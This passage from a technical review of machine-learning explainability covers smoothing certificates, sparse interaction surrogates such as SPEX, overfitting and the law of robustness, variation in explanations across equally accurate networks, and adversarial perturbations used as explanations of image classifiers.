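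Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet-50. It fell less for the Vision Transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small, but a later paper with two of the same authors calls the trade-off severe. When Xue and colleagues searched for changes that would alter the smoothed model's decision, the decision often stayed the same even after changes to as much as half of the image. That suggests the certified radii are conservative, though an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a proof.

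A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. With λ = 1/2, MuS smooths the three-word parity to a score of exactly 1/2 for every mask that keeps at least one word. Removing one word from the full input then leaves the smoothed score unchanged, although it always flips the original output.

### Estimating how often the decision changes

The later paper, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), gives a weaker guarantee that applies to the original model. It defines the stability rate as the share of masks that leave the predicted class unchanged, among all masks that add at most r features to an explanation. Querying the model on 150 random masks is enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with at least 90% confidence.

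Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability. If 22 random additions all leave the class unchanged, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of all such additions would change it. This is much weaker than the guarantee from MuS, which allows no exceptions. In their image experiments, an explanation kept 49 of 196 patches, so there were 10,879 ways to add at most two patches. More than a thousand of these could change the class without violating the certificate.

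The rate for a given radius also depends mostly on the largest additions. Nearly 99% of those 10,879 masks add exactly two patches, so the rate would hardly change even if every single-patch addition altered the class. Measuring each size of addition separately and reporting the lowest rate, an alternative that Jin and colleagues mention, would solve this problem.

In the tests on images, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones. The methods were harder to distinguish on RoBERTa. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

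Jin and colleagues explain this by expanding the score into products of features, as above. Random masking multiplies a term of order k by λ^k, because the term remains only if all k of its features are kept. MuS therefore suppresses high-order interactions most. With λ = 1/2, single-feature terms shrink to a half, pairwise terms to a quarter and three-way terms to an eighth.

They also prove a lower bound on the stability rate of 1 − Q/γ, where γ is how far the score can move before the decision changes and Q is a weighted sum of the coefficients' sizes. Smoothing improves the bound to 1 − λQ/γ. The published formula for Q omits terms that combine a selected feature with an added one. If the score is an AND of two words and the explanation contains one of them, the formula gives Q = 0, although adding the other word changes the score by 1. Including these terms corrects the formula and keeps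 the factor of λ.

The bound is only a partial explanation because it holds γ fixed. Smoothing also changes the explanation's score and can move it closer to the decision boundary. If a score is 1 when one word is present and the threshold is 0.5, smoothing with λ = 1/2 lowers the score to exactly the threshold.

### Sparse surrogates for language models

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a sparse linear surrogate to explain which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to its answer. It deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability of the original answer on the logit scale. It then fits the surrogate with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, so that only a few terms remain.

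In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite estimated a coefficient for each sentence from only 32 altered versions of the text. That would be too few if the coefficients were not sparse, but two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate was accurate.

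Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 altered texts, the method matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. One of their two measures is how accurately the surrogate ranks unseen masks by their effect, so a surrogate can score well even if it gets the sizes of the effects wrong.

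#### How much interactions add

SPEX looks for interactions as well as single-feature effects, without testing every combination. It uses the Fourier expansion and assumes that few of the coefficients are large. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose masks whose results reveal only the sums of groups of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them.
2. Repeat the queries with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction includes an odd number of the switched features.
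3. Identify the interaction from the pattern of signs, using an error-correcting code to tolerate some mistakes.
4. Subtract the interactions found so far and search the groups again.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks for each input. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require operations such as counting and addition, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles.

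| Input | Linear fit | Fit with all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
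| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

A dash means there were too many pairs to fit. Linear surrogates captured about 60% of the variation for long reviews but less than a third for short DROP passages. Adding interactions improved every result, but SPEX still missed 13% to 52% of the variation on average for inputs with 64 or more features, depending on the dataset and length. That range includes lengths not shown here. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, fitting all pairs did slightly better than SPEX.

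The scores for the shortest inputs are little evidence of accuracy on unseen masks, because SPEX's budget was 16,000 to 43,000 queries per input and an input with 14 features has only 16,384 masks. The 0.87 for short HotpotQA texts is therefore notably low. Even with results for many of the possible masks, a sparse surrogate missed 13% of the variation, perhaps because many small interactions remained.

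SHAP had an R² of −17.3 on the longest reviews, far worse than always guessing the average, but again the test does not match what Shapley values are defined to measure.

#### Masks close to the original input

A random mask removes about half of the features. With 100 features, fewer than one in 10^16 random masks removes ten or fewer. A high R² on random masks is therefore evidence about heavily damaged text, not about the deletion of one or two words. The model's responses to such damaged text may not be meaningful.

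Kang and colleagues also tested inputs closer to the original by removing only the few features that each surrogate predicted would matter most. For long inputs, removing the features selected by SPEX changed the output more than removing those selected by linear methods. This supports SPEX's ranking of features, though not the sizes of its predicted effects.

Investigators can also use interactions to form hypotheses and then check them. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The problem's last sentence is a warning that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, which should make the right answer easier, but SPEX gave many of the sentence's words negative values. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

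Image patches interact too. When a larger model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found that patches of the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately, and that different patches of the dog were partly redundant.

#### Fewer queries and a stronger assumption

Running tens of thousands of queries on a large model takes a lot of compute. Querying a smaller model instead takes less, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller models produce attributions less faithful to the original model.

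*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words interact strongly, for instance, pairs of them should too. To test this, the researchers took the strongest interactions in film reviews and captioned images and removed one feature at a time from each. Over 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest interactions. The test used 20 samples and surrogates that SPEX had fitted to an R² above 0.9, so the pattern may not hold where sparse surrogates fit badly.

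ProxySPEX fits a series of decision trees to the responses and converts them into Fourier coefficients. Keeping about 200 of these coefficients was enough to preserve the fit. Across inputs of roughly 60 to 500 features, ProxySPEX predicted responses to unseen masks about 15% to 25% better than sparse linear surrogates. As the number of queries grew, it kept improving after the linear surrogates had stopped.

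Like a linear fit, it handles parities poorly. Butler and colleagues built an artificial score from ten parities, each over five features and with no lower-order terms, and the trees fitted it poorly. A decision tree grows by choosing the single feature that best separates high scores from low ones, but in a parity every feature separates them equally badly until the tree has split on all the others. SPEX does not need a hierarchy, so it can in principle find an isolated parity, but it can fail if a function has many interactions of similar size.

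## Overfitting and whether accurate models are smooth

It is natural to trust an explanation more when the network behind it is accurate. A network that generalises, meaning that it does well on examples absent from its training data, must have learned general patterns. Its behaviour near an input should then reflect such a pattern, and not a quirk of one training example. This argument has three steps:

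1. A network that is accurate on new data has not overfitted.
2. A network that has not overfitted is smooth around real inputs.
3. Where a network is smooth, an explanation of its behaviour describes a general pattern.

Each step can fail because the argument treats four different properties as one. A network overfits if it fits patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new data. It interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. It has memorised an example if its output for that example depends on the example having been in the training data. It is rough if its score changes a lot when the input changes slightly.

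Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always 0, but 200 of the 1,000 training examples are mislabeled as 1. The table compares three models of these data.

| Model | Interpolates | Shape | Wrong on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | No | Flat | 0% |
| 0, with a spike one-millionth wide at each mislabelled example | Yes | Slopes of 2 million at the spikes | At most 0.02% |
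| The label of the nearest training example | Yes | Flat, with jumps between examples | About 20% |

The spiky model is almost perfectly accurate even though it has fitted 200 wrong labels and is extremely rough, so the first two steps fail. The nearest-example model is flat around every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Near a mislabelled example, an explanation of the model's behaviour would be stable but would describe one faulty record, so the third step fails too.

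### Networks that fit wrong labels

Researchers traditionally expected error on new data to fall and then rise as a model gets larger, because large models fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a different pattern, which they named double descent. Error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits every training example, and then falls again as the model grows further.

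In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) asked whether large networks fit wrong labels with spikes. They trained image networks of 64 widths on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 20% of the training labels. Each network was trained for 4,000 passes through the training set, without any of the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting. For each training image, they made copies with some of the finest detail removed, and measured the slope and curvature of the loss along paths through these copies.

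Both measures peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell rapidly in wider networks. The peaks were considerably higher around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones. In the widest networks, the loss was nearly flat around both kinds of image. These networks confidently gave a mislabelled image's wrong label to its altered copies too, so they resembled the nearest-example model more than the spiky one. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, without deliberate corruption.

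Gamba and colleagues also found that networks can be smooth without generalising well. In one experiment, they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes. Wide networks were smooth around all the training images, but double descent appeared only in the test error for the other 80 classes. In another experiment, they randomised every training label. Wide networks still became smooth, but their accuracy on new images was close to chance.

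One weakness of this study is that the loss can be flat where the network's score is steep. In a two-class network, let m be the score (logit) in favour of the training label. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is the slope of m divided by 1 + e^m. At m = 10, the loss is about 22,000 times flatter than the logit because the network is confident. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, avoided this problem by measuring the slopes of the network's outputs. These slopes also rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, in two kinds of convolutional network and in Vision Transformers. However, their "empirical Lipschitz constant" averages over training images, so it could miss a few very steep places.

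Although large networks are both more accurate and smoother than networks near the threshold, training can make a network more accurate but less smooth. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the steepest slope at any training example. In two small networks, it grew 63-fold and 40-fold between the start and end of training. It also grew in a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet.

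The double-descent experiments also used unusual training conditions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and Vision Transformers improve with size. It suggests that standard practices such as stopping training early may remove the peak.

More recent work has tested roughness as a sign of memorisation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures the curvature of the loss around each training example, averaged over the course of training. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a theory connecting this curvature to memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in models that generate images of faces, average curvature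 was a good indicator of whether the model was memorising its training set, but the curvature around a particular image was a poor predictor of how often the model copied it. If classifiers behave similarly, a user cannot tell from local smoothness alone whether the network has memorised a nearby example.

### Inflated confidence

Overfitting may show up as excessive confidence instead of roughness. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) studied a network as it overfit a medical dataset. At successive stages of training, they approximated its output by a sum of curves, one for each feature. After the point where training should have stopped, the main change appeared to be that the logits grew too large, making the network more confident than the data warranted. The researchers had expected the curves to become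 bumpier.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a visual comparison of five features on one dataset. A curve for a single feature also averages over the values of all the other features, so it could hide roughness that depends on several features at once.

Inflated confidence affects some explanations much more than others. Suppose the small model x1 + x1·x2, evaluated at (1, 1), is the logit of a two-class network, and overfitting triples that logit. The decision boundary, where the logit is zero, does not move.

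| | Score | Without x1 | Without x2 | Fall for x1 ÷ fall for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tripled logit | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Original probability | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| Tripled logit, as a probability | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 11 |

Occlusion on the logit gives the same relative importance before and after overfitting. Occlusion on the probability now makes x1 eleven times as important as x2, because the probability is so close to 1 that losing x2 barely lowers it. Both explanations are true of the overfitted network. Some of the growth in slopes that Khromov and Singh measured may come from this kind of scaling, since tripling every logit also triples every slope.

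### The law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to expect small networks to be rough when they fit noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d features must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot predict, and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ². The theorem has four conditions:

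- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above zero.
- The model fits the training data better than the noise level allows for, so it has fitted some of the noise.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them change the output only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

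Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on most of the data. The chance that its value differs from the average by t or more is at most 2·e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the dimension of the data and c is some constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. Because a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, it is very unlikely to match random labels of −1 and 1. The chance that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them matches all the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

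CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants and the factor ε/σ, L must be at least about 12 for a network with a million parameters and 4 for one with ten million. The bound falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function with about nd parameters that fits the data smoothly, so the formula has essentially the right form for such ideal data.

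#### How much the assumptions matter

The figures of 12 and 4 depend on uncertain assumptions about label noise and dimension. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in widely used datasets are wrong. If that share of the labels flips at random between −1 and 1, σ is 0.36, and a perfect fit gives ε/σ the same value. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet, and hope that the law holds with this number in place of d.

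Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of about ε·√(n/p), without the factor of √d, for any data of bounded size. The table shows how each change affects the bound for CIFAR-10, still ignoring constants.

| Version of the bound | 1 million parameters | 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| The same, with 3.3% of labels flipped | 4.4 | 1.4 |
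| √(nd/p) with 40 effective dimensions | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| √(n/p), without isoperimetry | 0.22 | 0.07 |

If every input has length 1, no two inputs are more than 2 apart, so any function that fits labels of both −1 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. A lower bound below 1 therefore adds no information. Wu and colleagues take their result to mean that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, but a weaker lower bound does not establish this, because the bound has to hold for every possible dataset, including very easy ones.

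They also proved a bound of about ε·n^(1/d), which applies regardless of how many parameters the model has. This bound matters only when the dataset is very large relative to the dimension of the data. Ignoring constants, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, and would be about 3 if the images had ten dimensions.

Two 2026 papers relax the law's assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* removes the limit on the weights for two-layer networks. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition on how the data concentrate. Peter's full bound holds only if a measure of the model's capacity is at most 61n. That measure is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters, so with n = 50,000 images the full bound does not cover networks with more than about 790,000 parameters. A weaker bound applies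 to those networks.

Peter also gives explicit constants, which are very small. For Gaussian data of the same size as CIFAR-10, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant of a million-parameter model is at most 0.012, compared with 12 if the constants are ignored. The law is better evidence of how smoothness depends on size than of how rough any particular network is.

#### Worst cases and averages

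Even a strong version of the law would not affect most explanations, because the Lipschitz constant measures only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. This is possible in high dimensions, where the steep areas around the training examples can fill a tiny share of the space. The law also gives only a lower bound, so a large network may still be rough. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, remained sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they had.

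von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a version about averages. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which does not change when the logits grow. If a classifier fits noisy labels too well, this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)) under their assumptions. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, that is 0.08 with a million parameters and 0.26 with ten million. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and were more accurate on new images. This supports the second step of the argument as a tendency among networks of different sizes, but does not show that smoothness caused the accuracy.

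Smoothness cannot undo overfitting, as a result by More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, makes clear. They measure a model's squared error at the worst input within a distance ρ of each example, and compare this error on training data and new data. For a model that fits noisy labels perfectly, the gap between the two is at least

σ² − (Lρ)²

When 3.3% of labels are flipped, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.12, just below the noise level of 0.13. The smoother the model, the larger the guaranteed gap. A smooth model that has fitted a wrong label also gives nearly the same wrong answer for every nearby input, as the wide networks did with mislabelled images.

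### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

Even if a network is accurate, smooth and free of overfitting, its explanations may reveal little about general patterns in the data. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in real data. Three models that output x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 are all smooth and give identical scores on every real input. With a baseline of zero, their attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each is correct for its own model.

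Trained networks differ in a similar way. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks. The networks in a pool differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, the random switching-off of units during training (dropout), or all three. The study used three tabular and two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, each pool's average accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.8%, and the standard deviation within a pool was at most half a percentage point.

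For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of these networks predicted different classes despite having similar accuracy. The figure is high partly because an image counts even if only one network out of as many as 100 differs from the rest. Two networks that are each right on 86.7% of the images can disagree on at most 26.6% of them.

Apicella and colleagues then compared explanations for pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They used occlusion and three methods based on gradients or on tracing the output back through the layers. For each pair, they measured the share of top-ranked features that the two explanations had in common, using the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%.

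The explanations varied noticeably between networks. On the tabular datasets, they generally overlapped least when the networks had different starting weights, and more when only the data order or dropout changed. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, and overlap hardly changed when Apicella and colleagues widened the permitted gap in accuracy from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Choosing image networks closer in accuracy therefore did little to make their explanations more alike.

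Two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are. Having more features only makes the overlap less variable. Chance agreement is therefore not more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 values, as they suggest. The study also covers only small networks, and does not show whether explanations of large language models vary as much.

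Explanations can also differ between types of model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compared a linear regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset. The two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even in those cases. On a credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations found for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

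### True of the model, informative about the data

Bordt and colleagues also trained one classifier on breast-cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Bordt and colleagues present this as a problem for explanations, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about cancer from them. But the similarity does not make either set of explanations unfaithful, because the score of a model trained on random labels also depends on its inputs.

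An explanation of an overfitted model can therefore be perfectly faithful. In the spiky model, an accurate explanation at a mislabelled example would show that moving the input by a millionth changes the answer from 1 to 0. This would not help predict new cases, but it would be very useful to a developer looking for faulty labels. A method that smoothed the spike away would describe the model less accurately at that point, even though it would describe the data better.

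How much overfitting matters depends on the claim someone wants to make. For example, an explanation of a network that classifies film reviews might highlight the word "plot" in one negative review.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deleting "plot" from this review changes this network's score | The scores with and without the word |
| This network generally treats "plot" as a negative sign | Tests on many reviews |
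| "Plot" is a sign of a negative review | Accuracy on new reviews, and similar results from other accurate networks |

Only the last claim requires that the network has not overfitted. Apicella and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting how much their attributions vary. If the attributions differ, each may still be accurate for its own network, but no single one is enough to explain the data.

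Agreement between networks is not conclusive either, because they may all have learned the same quirk. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would have done well on any test photographs with the same tag, and retraining it on the same photographs would probably have produced the same explanation. To find the problem, somebody had to notice that the tag had nothing to do with horses.

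## What adversarial perturbations reveal about a network

One run of the network is enough to check an adversarial perturbation. If a small change to a picture turns the answer from "cat" to "truck", the decision depends on something in that change, however the network behaves between the two pictures. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that an attribution method ranks as important, is harder to check. It usually relies on a linear approximation, and it shows where the important parts are but not why they matter.

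In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) argued on these grounds that adversarial perturbations could explain image networks better than heatmaps. The search for a perturbation uses the network's actual responses at every step, so it can follow bends that a linear approximation misses.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that if the original and altered images lie in the same linear region of the network, the smallest perturbation just follows the gradient. The perturbation can add information about nonlinear behaviour only if it leaves that region, which it usually will because the linear regions of trained networks tend to be much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary.

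### A chest X-ray and its heatmaps

Woods and colleagues trained a network to find lung nodules, using 247 chest X-rays. It found 66% of the nodules when allowed five false alarms per X-ray. They compared three explanations of its output for one X-ray. LIME selected patches that made no obvious sense. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to find influential regions, highlighted the edges of the nodule, which looked reasonable. But an adversarial perturbation too faint to see changed the output completely, and its location matched neither heatmap. Woods and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not reliably show what drove the network's output.

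Their premise was that an adversarial perturbation should mainly change the regions that a reliable explanation marks. But this can fail even for a linear model, where a linear approximation is exact. Let the score be

s(x1, x2) = x2 − 3·x1

at the input (0, 1), and let the decision change when the score falls to 0.5. With a baseline of zero, occlusion gives x1 an attribution of 0, because x1 is already zero, and x2 an attribution of 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary raises x1 by 0.15 and lowers x2 by 0.05. Most of the change falls on a feature that the heatmap leaves blank, yet both explanations are correct. In the same way, brightening an empty part of an X-ray might change a diagnosis even if that part contributed nothing to the original one.

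Adversarial perturbations also extend beyond the pixels that most affect the output. If a linear model is five times as sensitive to each pixel in a highlighted region as to each pixel elsewhere, and the region covers 1% of the image, about 80% of the smallest adversarial perturbation, measured by squared size, still falls outside the region. A mismatch between a perturbation and a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap is wrong. Woods and colleagues showed such a mismatch for a single X-ray and did not measure the overlap.

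### Larger changes to more robust networks

Adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks usually look like static, so people learn little from them. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that large perturbations of adversarially trained networks contain recognisable features. Woods and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by adding a penalty to the training loss, inspired by the Lipschitz constant:

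(ψ/N)·Σ (∂y/∂xj)²

Here y is the logit of a randomly chosen class, the sum runs over the N numbers in the image, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the slopes at the training images but doesn't limit how steep they can be elsewhere. Even if the slope at a training image is zero, the logit could change sharply right beside it, so they combined the penalty with adversarial training. They also replaced the ReLU with a similar function whose slope has no jumps.

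Their argument for the penalty assumes that the network is roughly linear near the input, which is the same assumption they criticise in heatmaps. To check it, they estimated from the average slope that typical attacks on an ImageNet network should change two of its logits by less than 50.7 in total. The measured change was 26.1. They took this as support for the assumption, but the change could also be below 50.7 in a nonlinear network.

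To measure robustness, they plotted accuracy against the permitted size of an attack and took the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive guess. The size of an attack is the root-mean-square change per colour value, where black is 0 and white is 1. The table shows their results for four versions of a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robustness area |
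|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Slope penalty and related changes | 68.7% | 0.0151 |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

The last network kept some predictive power against attacks of up to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for adversarial training alone, but it lost 19 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best robustness area was 0.0053, 2.4 times the previous record, but accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 65.6% for the ordinary network.

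#### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Even in the most robust network, the smallest changes that altered the decision were mostly invisible. Woods and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the change instead and searched for the one that most increased the probability of a chosen class. When they started from a photograph of a sandwich, the search for "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and the search for "horse" added legs.

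With a budget of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's explanations still looked like static. The adversarially trained network's explanations showed some recognisable features, but those for "car" and "cat" were hard to tell apart. Both networks trained with the slope penalty produced clear features.

A budget of 0.15 is more than twice the attack size at which the most robust network loses all predictive power. It equals a straight-line distance of about 8.3, while the decision boundary of the normally trained ResNet-50 discussed earlier was typically a little over 0.1 away. An explanation with this budget shows what the network responds to over a wide range, so it is not a close counterfactual for one decision.

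In one example, the robust network correctly classified a photograph as a cat. With the same budget, the search for "truck" reached a probability of 0.57, while the search for "cat" reached only 0.31. The truck explanation accurately shows that changes to this photograph can easily move the network towards "truck", but it doesn't explain why the network answered "cat".

People also have to interpret the altered pictures. The search for "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost removed its face. Woods and colleagues inferred from this that the network could not recognise a cat's face in that position. This is reasonable, but the search changed many things at once. Altering only the face and running the network again would test the inference directly.

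### Constraining the network's internal responses

Elliott and colleagues looked for readable perturbations of ordinary networks, without retraining them. They suspected that adversarial perturbations look like static because a small change to an image can grow from layer to layer until it overwhelms the output. To prevent this, they penalised changes in the network's internal responses as well as in the image. Their method looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

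(M(x′) − T)² + λ′·Σ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ·‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative once the decision has changed. The target T is −2. C_l(x) is the list of responses in layer l, and the sum covers a chosen set of layers. The permitted region is called a perceptual ball because computer-vision researchers use distances between internal responses to measure how similar two images look. With λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1, the objective penalizes changes in the internal responses far more heavily than changes in the image.

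The resulting perturbations are still invisible to the eye, but they concentrate on objects. Elliott and colleagues blurred them into heatmaps, drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with a box a person had drawn around the object. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a 19-layer network. A box failed if its overlap with the human box was less than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

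| Method | Failure rate with its best threshold |
|---|---|
| Perceptual ball, multiplied by the gradient | 0.41 |
| Perceptual ball | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 |
| Adversarial perturbation without the internal constraint | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 |
| Optimised masks | 0.52 |

The perceptual-ball method did best, though Elliott and colleagues had chosen its layers using 1,000 ImageNet images that were probably also in the test. Perturbations without the constraint also did slightly better than Grad-CAM. This suggests the mismatch in the chest X-ray may not be typical, at least after blurring.

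However, agreement with boxes that people drew is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

The constraint can also change which features seem important. Suppose a network multiplies x1 by 10 in its first internal unit, copies x2 into the second, and adds the two to get its score. The smallest change to the input that lowers the score by 1 reduces x1 by about 0.1 and x2 by about 0.01, so x1 seems more important. If the search instead minimises the change in the internal units, each unit falls by 0.5. This reduces x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.5, so x2 seems more important.

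Both perturbations lower the score by 1, but the second does not show that the network is ten times as sensitive to x1. Elliott and colleagues regard such sensitivity as a weakness that perturbations should not exploit. This is sensible if the aim is to find the object, but someone who wants to know how the network behaves needs to know about the sensitivity.

### Bracketing the decision boundary

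A single perturbation finds one point on the decision boundary. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use many perturbations to estimate the boundary's direction. Their method, Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, has three steps:

1. Add noise to the input to create 150 neighbours within a distance of 0.2.
2. Attack each neighbour until its class changes, then attack the result until it changes back. The two altered points form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary.
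3. Fit a logistic regression, a linear model that returns probabilities, to the pairs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME samples around the input, which may be far from the boundary, so nearly all of its samples can belong to one class, whereas ABLE's samples are always balanced between classes. The two methods can also assign different importances to the same model's features. For example, in the model x1 + x1·x2 with a decision threshold of 1, the gradient at the input (1, 1) makes x1 twice as important as x2. At the nearest point on the boundary, about (0.54, 0.87), x1 is about 3.5 times as important. A surrogate fitted very close to the input would return the first ratio, and one fitted to tight pairs around the boundary point would return the second.

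Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 networks, three for each of six tabular datasets. They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's. To measure stability, they compared the lists of top five features before and after a small change to the input, dividing the number of features the lists share by the number that appear in either.

| Method | Average fidelity | Average stability |
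|---|---|---|
| ABLE with a repeated gradient attack | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with a one-step gradient attack | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with an attack that uses only the network's outputs | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| CALIME, which samples according to inferred causal relations | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |

Some version of ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks. But the scores are not directly comparable, because each method was scored on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to fit points within 0.2 of the input, while the other methods had to fit the points their own sampling rules produced.

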